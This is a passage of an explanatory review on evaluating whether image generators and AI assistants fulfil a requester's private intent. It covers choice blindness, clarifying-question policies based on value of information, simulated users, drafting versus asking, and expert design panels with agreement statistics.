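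Suppose four of eight posters are watercolours, and the owner selects three of them but only one of the other four. The system starts every count at one, which prevents division by zero. It therefore records 4 selected watercolours, 2 rejected watercolours, 2 selected posters in other styles and 4 rejected ones. The odds ratio is

(4 × 4) / (2 × 2) = 4.

A style that hasn't appeared yet has a ratio of 1, so the next prompt is four times as likely to use watercolour as any one untried style. A round counts for very little when nearly all its pictures share a style, because the person had almost no choice of style.

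### With and without a visible reference

Wang and colleagues compared their system with APPO in two settings, using the same 15 participants. In the first, each participant tried to reproduce ten target pictures made by the same image generator. In the second, each completed ten sessions guided only by their own unstated aim. Sessions in both settings lasted up to 15 rounds.

With a target on the screen, participants took an average of 11.2 rounds with the new system and 13.9 with APPO. The final images were also closer to the targets, with a CLIP similarity of 0.865 compared with 0.831 and a structural similarity score of 0.314 compared with 0.216. Without a target, participants again needed fewer rounds with the new system. They reported less mental effort and frustration, and rated it higher for exploration and expressiveness.

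An evaluator can check whether satisfied participants got close to the goal only in the first setting, where the target is visible. In the second, someone who stops after five rounds may have found the right picture or may have lowered their standards. The questionnaires asked about effort and creative support, which don't show how well the picture fits the goal. These results are good evidence that people preferred working with the new system. To conclude that it also served their private goals better, we must assume that its advantage with visible targets holds for private ones.

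Wang and colleagues told participants to keep their preferences stable throughout a session, because the system is designed to converge on one fixed intent. Real requesters can change their minds, so it is less certain that the study represents them. Li and colleagues treat a changed goal as a new task, although they acknowledge that people often refine their goals as they see results. They suggest that future systems could give more weight to recent choices.

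The number of rounds is also a poor basis for comparing studies. People using APPO with a visible target took fewer than four rounds in the study by Li and colleagues, but nearly 14 in the one by Wang and colleagues. The studies used different targets and image generators, and the second group may have been stricter about what counted as close enough.

### Why the requester can be wrong

So far, the requester's choices and final verdict have been the standard for judging a system. Psychologists have good reasons to doubt both. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people often chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize, but put a higher price on a bet with a small chance of a large prize. Slovic later argued that people construct many preferences while choosing, rather than recalling them. If so, the owner might choose the blue poster from a pair but rate the rustic one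 higher, and neither answer would reveal a preference she already had.

People can also fail to notice when they receive something they didn't choose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time, and no more than 26 percent when swaps they mentioned later were included. They were no better at noticing swaps between faces that looked very different.

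Many then gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

Experiments with food have found similar results. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas and choose one, then secretly switched the contents before the shoppers sampled their choice again. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even for jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

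In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the effect with AI-written text. Fifty people compared pairs of answers, and 200 times the next page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed 9 percent of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" for a detail that the chosen answer didn't contain.

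Participants in these experiments had no purpose of their own for the faces, jams or answers, so the figures probably overstate how often a requester would miss a swap. Wu reports that people in earlier work noticed between a third and a half of the changes to their stated moral and political views, which they had held before the experiment. The bakery owner would almost certainly notice an orange shopfront but might not notice a different border. Inattention doesn't seem to fully explain the misses, since *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people miss the changes even when researchers take attention and engagement into account. Some people may also retain more than they report, since some of Wu's participants who didn't object gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

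In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people also make the opposite mistake, confidently rejecting an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. A requester might similarly reject a suitable poster because she thinks she clicked on the wrong one, though nobody seems to have tested this with creative work.

These errors can affect what people want next. In the study by Vogel and colleagues, rejecting the right face changed participants' later preferences. Wu cites work in which people who had received the wrong face carried the false preference into later choices. A generator's first image could have a similar effect without any trick. After seeing the poster with maple leaves and gold script, the owner may ask for fewer leaves and a paler gold. She might then approve the fifth version because it improves on the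 first, even though she would have preferred a plain blue poster if she had seen one at the start.

### When a changed goal is a discovery

Designers would object that changing the goal is often part of doing the work well. In 2001, Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross described creative design as developing the problem and the solution together, after studying nine experienced industrial designers who thought aloud as they worked. On this view, a client who sticks to her first brief may get worse work than one who learns from the drafts. The owner might see a picture of a commuter holding a loaf and realise that the poster should be about breakfast on the bus. It would be wrong to mark the system down because she hadn't asked for that at the beginning.

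Some of Wen and colleagues' participants described this kind of discovery. One wrote, "The question about lighting made me realize I cared about that." The researchers call this evidence anecdotal.

The participant's remark doesn't show whether the question revealed a preference or created one. People who gave reasons for choices they hadn't made sounded equally sincere. An evaluator could investigate by taking people with similar briefs and randomly assigning half to see a warm, rustic draft first and half a cool, plain one. If the first group consistently ends up asking for rustic posters and the second for plain ones, the system is shaping their goals.

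That result would not make every change a mistake. The owner may have good reasons for preferring the breakfast poster, whichever draft gave her the idea. But if she only saw the breakfast version develop, she has not had the chance to compare it with a good poster that serves her original aim. A useful test is to remind her of that aim, show her such a poster, and ask which she prefers.

### A procedure for measuring a private goal

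An evaluator can check the requester's verdict by collecting evidence at four points. Wen et al., Li et al. and Wang et al. didn't use the whole procedure, so it remains a proposal. Other researchers have tested some of its parts in different settings.

| Evidence | What it can catch | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| A brief written before any output | A goal that changes during the session | Proposal |
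| A blind choice among decoys | Approval that comes from effort, politeness or inattention | Proposal; researchers have tested related swaps with faces, food and text |
| A second verdict after a delay | Satisfaction that fades | Wilson and colleagues tested it with ready-made posters; proposal for generated work |
| Editing before use | Faults that a rating doesn't reveal | Researchers have used edits to learn preferences; proposal as a measure of intent fulfilment |

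Before seeing any pictures, the owner writes a brief that states what the poster is for, who should notice it, what it must contain and what she hasn't decided. She also marks how sure she is of each point. The system receives only the prompt she would normally write, not the brief. The evaluator can then see which unstated requirements the system discovered and which goals changed along the way.

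Writing the brief could itself affect the requester's preferences, as writing reasons did in the poster experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Asking her what the work should do would be safer than asking why she likes certain styles. The brief may also lead her to write a better prompt than usual. To estimate these effects, the evaluator can have a random half of requesters skip the brief, then compare their prompts and final verdicts with those of the other half. The goals of those who skip it would be harder to track.

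The owner will recognise the poster she has just spent 15 minutes developing, so for a blind choice the evaluator can generate a new image from her final prompt and mix it with three others. These come from her original prompt, an automatic rewrite of that prompt, and another bakery owner's final prompt. All four images should use the same generator and include the same basic facts, such as the shop's name and opening date. She then picks the one that best serves her purpose, or says that none does.

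If 40 requesters each picked one of four images at random, about 10 would pick the one from the final prompt. Sixteen or more would do so only about 3 percent of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for that result. A single requester's choice is much weaker evidence. The test also evaluates the final prompt, not the particular picture the requester approved, so it would miss any improvements she made by editing that picture directly.

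The evaluator could add a choice-blindness check by occasionally presenting a rejected image as the selected one. If requesters accept most of these substitutions, their approval of the real images is weak evidence that those images match what they meant. Because the check deceives requesters, the evaluator would need to explain it to them afterwards. The evaluator should also run it in a separate session, since anyone who notices a substitution will be suspicious from then on. Johansson and colleagues corrected for this suspicion by also analysing their results without the trials that followed a participant's first detection.

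**Delayed rating.** Relief at finishing, or pride in the work, can raise a rating given immediately after the session. The evaluator should therefore ask again a few weeks later, as Wilson and colleagues did by telephone, and show the owner the poster beside her original brief. Asking what has changed since the session helps to distinguish a poor result from a change in her circumstances. If her shop has moved, for example, she may dislike a poster that was perfect at the time. She can also report what happened when she used the poster, although a busy opening day might be due more to the weather than to the poster.

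The owner's changes to the poster before printing show what she wasn't willing to accept. Li and colleagues describe a system by Gao and colleagues that learns preferences by comparing its original output with the user's edited version. Measuring intent fulfilment from edits requires more care, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Correcting the opening date may alter only a few pixels, but the poster is useless with the wrong date, whereas changing the background from cream to white alters most of the picture and may hardly matter to her. It would be more informative to record the time spent, the reason for each change and whether she could have used the poster without it.

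A lack of edits is ambiguous too. The poster may be perfect, or the requester may lack the skill to fix it or have thrown it away. A similar problem arose in Wen and colleagues' study, where participants chose "Other" in only 4.6 percent of their answers and 46 of the 64 never used it. The researchers note that this could mean the options covered what people wanted, or that typing an answer was too much trouble. An evaluator should at least record whether the requester used the work, and ask people who left it unchanged whether they would have fixed anything.

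The four kinds of evidence are most useful when they conflict. Suppose the final poster departs from the brief, but the owner picks an image generated from its prompt over the decoys, still prefers the poster a month later and has printed it with only a small correction. She probably discovered that she wanted something other than what the brief described. If she can't distinguish that image from the decoys and loses interest in the poster within a week, her approval on the day was weak evidence that it was what she wanted. If the poster satisfies every line of the brief and she still rejects it, the brief probably left out something important, and the evaluator should ask her what it was before blaming the system.

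## Deciding whether to ask a clarifying question, and which one

Every question takes the requester's time, and Wen and colleagues found that the answer isn't always worth that time. A system that questions people needs a clarification policy, a rule for deciding whether to ask, what to ask and when to stop. Several recent systems base that rule on the value of information, meaning how much better the result should be if the system learns an answer before it acts.

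### The value of a question

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

Write y for a possible picture, U(y) for how well it serves the requester, and o for the answer to a question q. The value of asking is

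V(q) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | o] ] − max_y E[U(y)] − c(q).

The first term is the expected quality of the best picture the system could make after the answer, averaged over the answers the requester might give. The second is the expected quality of the best picture it could make now. The last, c(q), is the penalty for asking, in the same units. M R and colleagues leave the penalty out of their own formula and limit the number of questions instead.

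Suppose the food in a picture could be any of ten things, all equally likely, and accounts for 0.10 of the picture's value to the requester. A guess will be right one time in ten, so it is worth 0.01 on average. Asking secures the full 0.10, so the question is worth 0.09. The table is equally likely to be wood or glass, and it accounts for 0.60 of the value. A guess is worth 0.30 on average and an answer 0.60, so this question is worth 0.30. If each question takes time and patience worth 0.10 to the requester, the assistant should ask about the table and guess the food.

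A system that asked about the detail it was least sure of would start with the food, because ten equally likely foods have an entropy of 3.3 bits and two equally likely tables have only 1 bit. Wen and colleagues multiply entropy by importance, which puts the table first here (0.60 against 0.33) but can also favor the wrong question. If the food's weight doubled to 0.2, its score would rise to 0.66 and overtake the table's, even though asking about the food would be worth only 0.18. This happens because entropy keeps growing with the number of options, while an answer can never add more than the detail is worth. An entropy score also gives no natural point at which to stop asking, because it isn't in the same units as the penalty for asking a question.

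These ideas long predate image generators. In 1999, Eric Horvitz published principles for software that shares a task with its user, including allowing for uncertainty about the user's goals and using dialogue to resolve the most important uncertainties after weighing the burden of asking. In 2002, Craig Boutilier treated preference elicitation as a sequence of decisions in which one answer can make the next question useful. Asking the bakery owner whether she has photographs of the shop doesn't improve the poster by itself, but if she says yes, asking to see them could help a great deal. A calculation that looks only one question ahead would give the first question no value.

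The value of a question also depends on what the system could do without asking. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) scores a shopping assistant's question against its best alternative, such as using a sensible default or searching for the answer. If the bakery's opening date is on its website, asking for it only saves a search. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that an answer has no value as information if it doesn't change what the system believes, what it should do, or what it is allowed to do. For example, the system shouldn't ask the owner whether she would like the poster to look professional, because it can already assume she would.

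### Estimating the value in practice

A system has to estimate a requester's weights and probabilities. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a language model for every step. In their test on ambiguous factual questions, the model writes five guesses at what the person meant and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then drafts five clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates possible answers, revises the weights on its guesses and estimates how good its final response would be. The system asks the best question only if its estimated value, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than that of responding immediately.

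With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that tried to reduce uncertainty gave about equally correct responses but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The researchers also tested simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, their system satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar calculation did at least as well as confidence thresholds tuned by hand for each of four tasks, which included flight booking and medical diagnosis.

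These results support the theory, but flights and recipes have clearer success criteria than posters. For a poster, the system must also estimate how much this requester cares about each detail. Suppose a bakery owner would insist on only one detail, the shade of blue. If the system gives the shade a weight of 0.05 because most people wouldn't mind which one it used, it will never ask about it.

### Questions from a belief graph

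One way to deal with bad estimates is to let the requester see and correct them. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn each prompt into a belief graph, which lists the objects that might appear in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them, with a probability and an importance score for each. For a prompt asking for a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might show a 9 percent chance that the food is American and a 35 percent chance that the picture includes a fork. The user can edit the graph directly or answer questions, and the system then updates its prompt and builds a new graph.

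Hahn and colleagues tried three ways of choosing questions. The first used a formula that multiplied importance, uncertainty and the chance that the object appears. In the second, a language model received the graph and wrote the question. In the third, a language model received only the conversation and some written principles, such as avoiding repetition and making questions easy to answer.

They tested all three with simulated users, who each had a full description of a target image. On 30 design scenes, DINOv2 similarity to the target was 0.544 with the original prompt. After 15 questions, it was 0.594 with the formula, 0.642 with the language model given the graph, and 0.692 with the language model without the graph. The formula sometimes produced pointless questions, such as whether the picture contained a cake when the prompt had already mentioned one. The model given the graph relied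 too much on the importance scores, so poor scores led to poor questions. The language models of 2024 were evidently better at writing good questions than at estimating the numbers for a formula. A belief graph may still be useful as something the requester can edit, but this test didn't measure that.

People ranked four images for each target, three from the question-asking versions and one from the original prompt. Hahn and colleagues report that the question-asking versions came first in more than 80 percent of cases, but with three of the four images, they would have come first 75 percent of the time by chance. Comparing single versions with the original prompt is more informative. On the design scenes, the version without the graph ranked first for content 36.5 percent of the time, against 12.7 percent for the original prompt. On a set of detailed everyday images, the figures were much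 closer, at 24.4 and 21.5 percent.

In a separate survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 91 percent thought clarifying questions could help or were likely to help them. But they were judging a proposed feature, and no real requester answered the system's questions in the main tests.

### Learning to ask by hiding details

Hahn and colleagues told language models how to ask questions, whereas M R and colleagues trained one to ask them, using descriptions with information removed. A language model split each of 479 very detailed photograph descriptions into 20 to 45 details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is there a tree?". The researchers hid between one and 15 details, choosing important ones more often, and the language model wrote a short request containing the rest.

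One request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It omits eight details, including the black horse and buggy on the sign, the blue sky and a tree. The assistant sees only this request and questions a simulated user, which has the whole description but must answer only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes a full description for the image generator, and another model counts the omitted details that this description includes. If it includes six of the eight, the reward is 0.75.

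During training, the assistant held 32 conversations about each request. Each conversation's score was its reward minus the average reward for that request, so a reward of 0.75 against an average of 0.50 gave a score of +0.25. Training made the assistant's choices in a conversation more likely in future if the score was positive and less likely if it was negative. Details that anyone could guess from the request raised the rewards of most conversations, and therefore the average, so they had little effect on any one conversation's score.

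The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When it could ask a patient simulated user one question for each hidden detail, it recovered 27.7 percent of the details before training and 78.2 percent afterwards. M R and colleagues checked whether it had only become better at guessing. Without questions, it recovered 14.8 percent before training and 13.6 percent afterwards, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Asking questions therefore added about 13 percentage points before training and 65 afterwards. A second assistant, which they trained on users who might stop answering, did gain 3.4 points without questions.

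This control is strong evidence that the assistant learned to get more from its questions, but weaker evidence that it learned which details are valuable, because the training reward counted every detail equally. The assistant would have received the same reward for recovering the breakfast food as for recovering the table. Rescoring the results with importance weights from a language model didn't change the ranking of any assistant, but those weights describe what matters in a typical picture rather than what matters to a particular requester.

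The assistant also learned to ask broader questions. It often asked what to include in the background or foreground, whereas the untrained model asked whether something was on the left or what colour it was. The researchers had told the simulated user to give one detail at a time, but 31 percent of its answers to the trained assistant contained two or more hidden details. They argue that the assistant wasn't exploiting the simulated user, because it had asked, at least in general terms, about 99 percent of the details in the answers. That seems fair, but a broad question leaves more of the work to the requester. Someone with a photograph in front of them can easily say what is in the background, but the bakery owner may not have thought about it.

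### The study with people

M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, the participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt for it and answered up to 15 questions, one at a time, stopping whenever they liked. The system then generated a single image. Each person did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. The photograph was the target, so participants never had to work out what they wanted.

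| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Gain in similarity between the image and the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Gain in similarity between the final prompt and a full description of the photograph | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |

The gains measure how much closer the final version came to the target than the participant's first prompt did. They were roughly twice as large with the trained assistant, but both were small in absolute terms. For the images, the difference was 0.0075 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers adjusted for the photograph and the number of questions answered, the advantage was 0.0141, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.0045 to 0.0237. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance,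 but the researchers did not ask people whether they could see it.

Training had a larger effect with simulated users, increasing similarity between images by about 0.05 on average. One likely reason is that real people left less out of their first prompts. Half of those prompts had at least 74 words, whereas the simulated requests were one to three sentences long, with up to 15 details missing. People also answered only about three questions, so the assistant had fewer chances to help. Training made a significant difference when people answered three to five questions, but not when they answered one or none.

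Participants answered fewer questions from the trained assistant but did not read and write less, because each question was about 21 words longer on average, after adjustment, and each answer about 17 words longer. Rounds were still about a minute and a half shorter. Some of that difference may have been waiting time, because the untrained assistant generated twice as much text per round, mostly in hidden reasoning. The researchers suggest that people stopped earlier because they felt they had said enough, but the long questions might also have put them off. Asking participants why they stopped would have helped to separate these explanations.

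The study also doesn't show how much training is necessary, because it compared a small trained model with its untrained version, not with a stronger model following good instructions. A designer choosing between the small trained model and the stronger one would need a different experiment.

### Asking too little and too much

Participants decided when to stop in that study, but a deployed system often has to decide for itself. M R and colleagues tested this with simulated users, allowing up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details. With patient users, the trained assistant asked 1.9 fewer questions than when the number was fixed, and the one trained on impatient users asked 4.8 fewer. Recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points across the settings. This isn't very surprising, because training had always fixed the number of questions and never rewarded the assistants for stopping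 at the right time.

More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini ordinary instructions to reason and act, then varied its reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it asked for very little clarification, and other reasoning models showed similar patterns. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra effort to improve their responses, not to check whether they have understood the request.

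Asking too many questions is also wasteful. On the cooking tasks, a version of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system given no examples satisfied about as many preferences as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. The waste is worse when several agents work for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that an agent that searches for missing information leaves the person free to help with other tasks.

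Telling a model that someone's time is valuable can make it ask fewer questions, but it can also make it perform worse. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64.9 percent when it could ask a supervisor questions. When its instructions described the user as a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent factual failures, the score fell to 56 percent, although each question contributed more. Which result is better depends on how much worse an outcome the person would accept to avoid another question, and the bakery owner might accept a worse one on a Saturday morning than on a Monday evening.

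M R and colleagues found that practice with impatient simulated users didn't help an assistant learn to ask the most important questions first. When tested with impatient users and a fixed number of questions, the assistant trained on such users recovered 65.9 percent of hidden details, compared with 69.1 percent for the one trained on patient users. When the assistants could decide when to stop asking, they recovered 57.7 and 61.9 percent, respectively.

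The way they simulated impatience may explain this. The chance that a user would answer at most b of B questions was (b/B)^1.5, whatever the assistant asked. With ten questions, for example, there was a 35 percent chance that the user would answer five or fewer. Because users left at random, the assistant could not keep them longer by asking questions that were more worthwhile or easier to answer. Real people probably do respond to such things. The researchers propose that future simulated users should become less patient as less important information remains.

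A question can still be useful if the user doesn't answer it. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a system that generates small apps and marks parts the user might want to change. Twelve people rated the marks they had ignored almost as useful as those they had acted on, at 3.92 and 4.02 out of 5. Some said that seeing an alternative confirmed that they liked what they had. People acted on 24 percent of marks the first time they appeared, but on only 13 to 15 percent when marks they had ignored reappeared.

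### What simulated users get wrong

Almost all the evidence for these policies comes from simulated users, because training requires far more conversations than people could hold. Simulated users tend to reveal everything at once, a known fault that M R and colleagues dealt with by instructing theirs to answer only the question. They couldn't remove its certainty, though. When its description didn't cover something, the simulated user said it had no preference, whereas a real requester might start to form one.

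Outside the GPT series, Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's capability and how realistically it simulates users, and GPT-5.1 overrated customer service by 18 percent of the rating scale. The four models in that study that were trained to imitate users mostly scored below general-purpose models. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. M R and colleagues recruited only native English speakers for their human study, so we can't tell from it whether the trained assistant would help everyone equally.

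Simulated users can also favour one system over another without anyone noticing. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give more favourable feedback to one agent. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but three existing sets of tests for simulated users did not detect the bias. Such bias is a particular risk when the same language model is both assistant and simulated user, because language models can favour their own output.

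A simulated user can still be good enough for training. The one used by M R and colleagues was certain of its goal and impatient in an unrealistic way, yet it produced an assistant that helped real people reproduce photographs. The simulation did not predict how large the benefit would be or how many questions people would answer, so it is reasonable to use simulated users to develop a policy, but only tests with people can show how much the policy helps. For creative work, those people need goals of their own, because recovering details measures how much the assistant found out, and a requester can dislike a picture that contains every detail they mentioned.

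### Asking first or showing a draft first

A system can also learn what someone wants by making a draft and waiting for corrections. In the breakfast example, this should be the better choice as long as the penalty for a correction is less than twice the penalty for a question. If the assistant asks about the table first, the table contributes 0.60 minus the 0.10 penalty for asking, or 0.50. If it guesses, it is right half the time, and the other half the requester has to ask for a correction. Showing a draft is therefore worth 0.55 on average if the penalty for a correction is 0.10, and 0.45 if it is 0.30.

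This assumes that the requester spots the mistake and that one correction fixes it. Experiments on choice blindness cast doubt on the first assumption. If the requester missed half of the wrong tables, a draft would be worth only 0.425 even if corrections took little effort, and the catalogue's customers would still see the wrong table in the cases the requester missed. However, one draft can test guesses about the food, the light and the table, which would otherwise take several questions.

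Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included this choice in their calculations. In a test with a small Llama model, they let simulated users correct the assistant's response. Their system then asked fewer questions, and it needed less clarification in total than any of the other methods, counting corrections. Again, however, these users knew exactly what they meant and could recognise a wrong answer.

The study by Kim and colleagues gives the best reason to show something early. Participants said that 63 percent of the preferences they rated emerged when they saw a mark in the app, and that they already had the rest in mind. A question asked beforehand might have missed many of the new preferences. However, the sample was small, and people can't always tell when a preference began.

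A draft that looks finished can make people less likely to consider alternatives. In an earlier study by the same researchers, ten people reviewed polished apps, and one said that "having already seen it, my thinking converged on it". Another thought that plain boxes would have seemed easier to change. In the later study, participants acted on 47 percent of the rough sketches they saw, compared with 42 percent of all marks. That difference is small, so the evidence for rough drafts is mainly what people said. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) suggests matching the draft to what is uncertain, for example by writing one complete paragraph to check a report's tone. It also suggests adding comments about possible alternatives so that people don't become fixed on the first version.

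Drafts are most useful when changes are easy to make. *Editable Visual Design* (2026) describes a system that generates a picture of a finished design before writing any code, because the user can reject the direction most easily at that point. Later changes can be harder to control. In *PaperBanana-Interact* (2026), people refined scientific diagrams through chat, and some reported that the process introduced new problems. Better editing tools make corrections easier, which strengthens the case for drafting first. Participants in *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (2026) rated drawing on the image, with or without text, as better for gradual refinement than text alone. *GenTune* (2025) links parts of a prompt to parts of the image, and most of its users preferred it to their usual way of refining images. One said they had previously kept changing prompts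 without knowing what the words referred to.

The evidence for asking first is clearest when the request lacks facts. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) tested language models on vague requests for software. Every model produced better requirements documents after asking questions, and the largest gains were in specific requirements that the request had left out. But the paper compared asking questions with asking none, not with showing a draft and correcting it.

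Many systems now both ask questions before generating and accept changes afterward. *T2I-Copilot* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an astronaut with a flag patch. Without clarification, the image generator Imagen 3 tends to draw an American flag and HunyuanDiT a Chinese one. T2I-Copilot can ask which flag the person wants or choose one itself, and the user can set how freely it makes such choices. It then generates an image, checks it and accepts requests for changes. People also mix the two approaches when they can. Participants in the study by Wen and colleagues answered a few visual questions between one image and the next.

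For the bakery poster, a sensible order would be to ask for the opening date and whether the shop has fixed colours, then show several rough designs. A draft can't supply the correct date, but the owner may not know which layout she prefers until she sees one. Nobody appears to have tested this order against the alternatives with people pursuing their own creative goals. An experiment could randomly assign requesters to answer questions first, see a draft first or do both, with the same generator and total time. Requesters should then judge the final images using the blind choice and delayed rating described earlier, because people who have just answered ten questions may feel that the result must be what they asked for.

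## Having designers and other professionals judge the results

The bakery owner can say whether a poster is what she meant, but she may not notice that its gold script will be illegible on a flyer or that the printer will trim off the date. A panel of designers can catch such faults, and it can also compare systems when there is no requester to ask. The designers know only what the owner or the evaluator tells them about her intent, so the value of their judgments depends heavily on how the evaluator sets up the panel.

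### Setting up a panel

Panel members should do the kind of work they are judging. For the Human Creativity Benchmark, Hopkins and colleagues recruited 28 professionals from a freelancer network and assigned them to fields that matched their skills, such as advertising images or landing pages (the pages visitors see first). A typographer could judge the lettering on the bakery poster, but someone who designs for small shops would have a better idea of whether commuters will stop to read it.

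The evaluator also has to decide which brief the judges see. If they see only a shop owner's prompt, "a warm poster for our autumn opening", a poster with maple leaves will do well. If they also see the private brief she wrote beforehand, which mentions her blue shopfront and the commuters, they can judge the posters more closely against her intent. The evaluator could show a random half of the panel only the prompt and the other half both briefs. A poster that scores much better with the judges who saw only the prompt probably follows it but misses what it left out.

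Judges shouldn't know which system made a design, because they may have opinions about the company behind it. Hopkins and colleagues gave the systems code names and showed their designs in random positions. Reviewers for *Design Creativity Bench* (2026), who compared 100 pairs of designs, also didn't know each design's automatic score or what type of comparison they were making. They only had to decide whether a client would accept the pair as two distinct designs or whether one was a rehash of the other. They had to judge the composition and discount the subject, since two bakery posters can both show bread and still be very different designs.

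Judges can show which designs they prefer overall by choosing between them two at a time. Four posters make only six pairs, so one person can compare them all, but ten posters make 45. A choice between two posters doesn't show whether either is good enough to use, so the evaluator should also ask judges whether they would send each one to the client.

Rating each quality separately can reveal differences that an overall preference hides. In *Creativity in the Age of AI* (2024), experts rated designs that people made with generative AI 13 percent higher for creativity and 23 percent higher for unconventionality than designs made without it, but found no significant difference in usefulness, visual appeal or fit with the client's organisation. A client who saw only the creativity scores might have paid for AI-supported designs expecting them to be more useful or a better fit, which the ratings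 did not show.

Judges don't always rate each scale independently, though. In the last stage of the Human Creativity Benchmark, ratings for usability and visual appeal had a correlation of 0.82. Attractive designs may really have been more usable, or judges may have let their general opinion of a design influence both ratings. Before giving these ratings, they had compared the designs in pairs and seen the resulting ranking. Having different judges rate each scale would show how much of the correlation remains when nobody rates the same design on both.

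Judges should also write down their reasons, but only after choosing, because Wilson and colleagues' experiment with free posters suggests that giving reasons first can change the choice. The reasons show a designer what to fix and what judges were paying attention to. In the advertising part of the benchmark, typography accounted for 3 percent of the themes judges mentioned for early ideas and about 34 percent for nearly finished images.

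### Agreement as the sign of a valid measure

Psychologists have used expert panels to study creativity for decades. Amabile and Pillemer recall that the most prominent research of the mid-1970s compared celebrated architects, mathematicians and writers with less accomplished peers. In 1982, Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique, which assesses the work instead of the person. A work counts as creative to the extent that people familiar with the field independently agree that it is. These judges look at the works in random order and rate them against one another.

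Amabile gave the judges no definition of creativity. In *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, Jeffries (2012) calls this a radical departure from the norms of the time, because judges don't need to know why a work is creative as long as they agree that it is. The technique is now widely accepted, and Cseh and Jeffries note its reputation as a gold standard in their critical review, *A scattered CAT*.

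Expert agreement can validate creativity ratings only because Amabile defined creativity as what experts independently call creative. Intent fulfilment depends instead on what the person meant. Five designers might all admire the gold script on a poster that isn't what the owner wanted, and their agreement would show only that they share a standard.

High reliability can also hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose the ratings of any two judges have an average correlation of r. The reliability of the average rating from k judges is then

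R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If the correlation between two judges' ratings is only 0.2, the average rating has a reliability of 0.56 with five judges, 0.83 with 20 and 0.93 with 50. A second panel of 50 similar judges would produce nearly the same averages, even though any two of its members would agree on very little. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) found that different people's ratings of abstract art had a correlation of about 0.2, but the average rating had a reliability of 0.92. A panel's reliability therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of judges.

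### The Human Creativity Benchmark

Hopkins and colleagues question whether experts should agree. They argue that disagreement between professionals often reflects real differences in taste, and that combining their judgements into one score hides those differences.

The benchmark covers landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. In each field, four AI models responded to prompts based on professionals' own work. The prompts covered three stages: exploring ideas, developing a chosen direction into a mockup, and making specific edits to a nearly finished design. About five judges in each field compared the four results in pairs, then rated each one from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal.

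The researchers report about 15,000 judgements, made up of 5,940 pairwise choices, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written responses. The dataset they released lists only 3,174 pairwise choices, so the number of separate comparisons may be smaller than reported.

To measure agreement, they used Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all judges gave the same ranking. With m judges and n designs, the formula is

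W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

Each design's total is the sum of the ranks the judges gave it, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If the judges agree, some designs have low totals and others high ones, so S is large.

Suppose three judges rank posters A, B, C and D as 1234, 1243 and 2134, where the first digit is A's rank, the second is B's and so on. The posters' totals are 4, 5, 10 and 11, and the average is 7.5. The squared differences are 12.25, 6.25, 6.25 and 12.25, so S is 37 and

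W = (12 × 37) / (9 × 60) = 0.82.

If the rankings are 1234, 4321 and 2143, the totals are 7, 6, 9 and 8. S is only 5, and W falls to 0.11.

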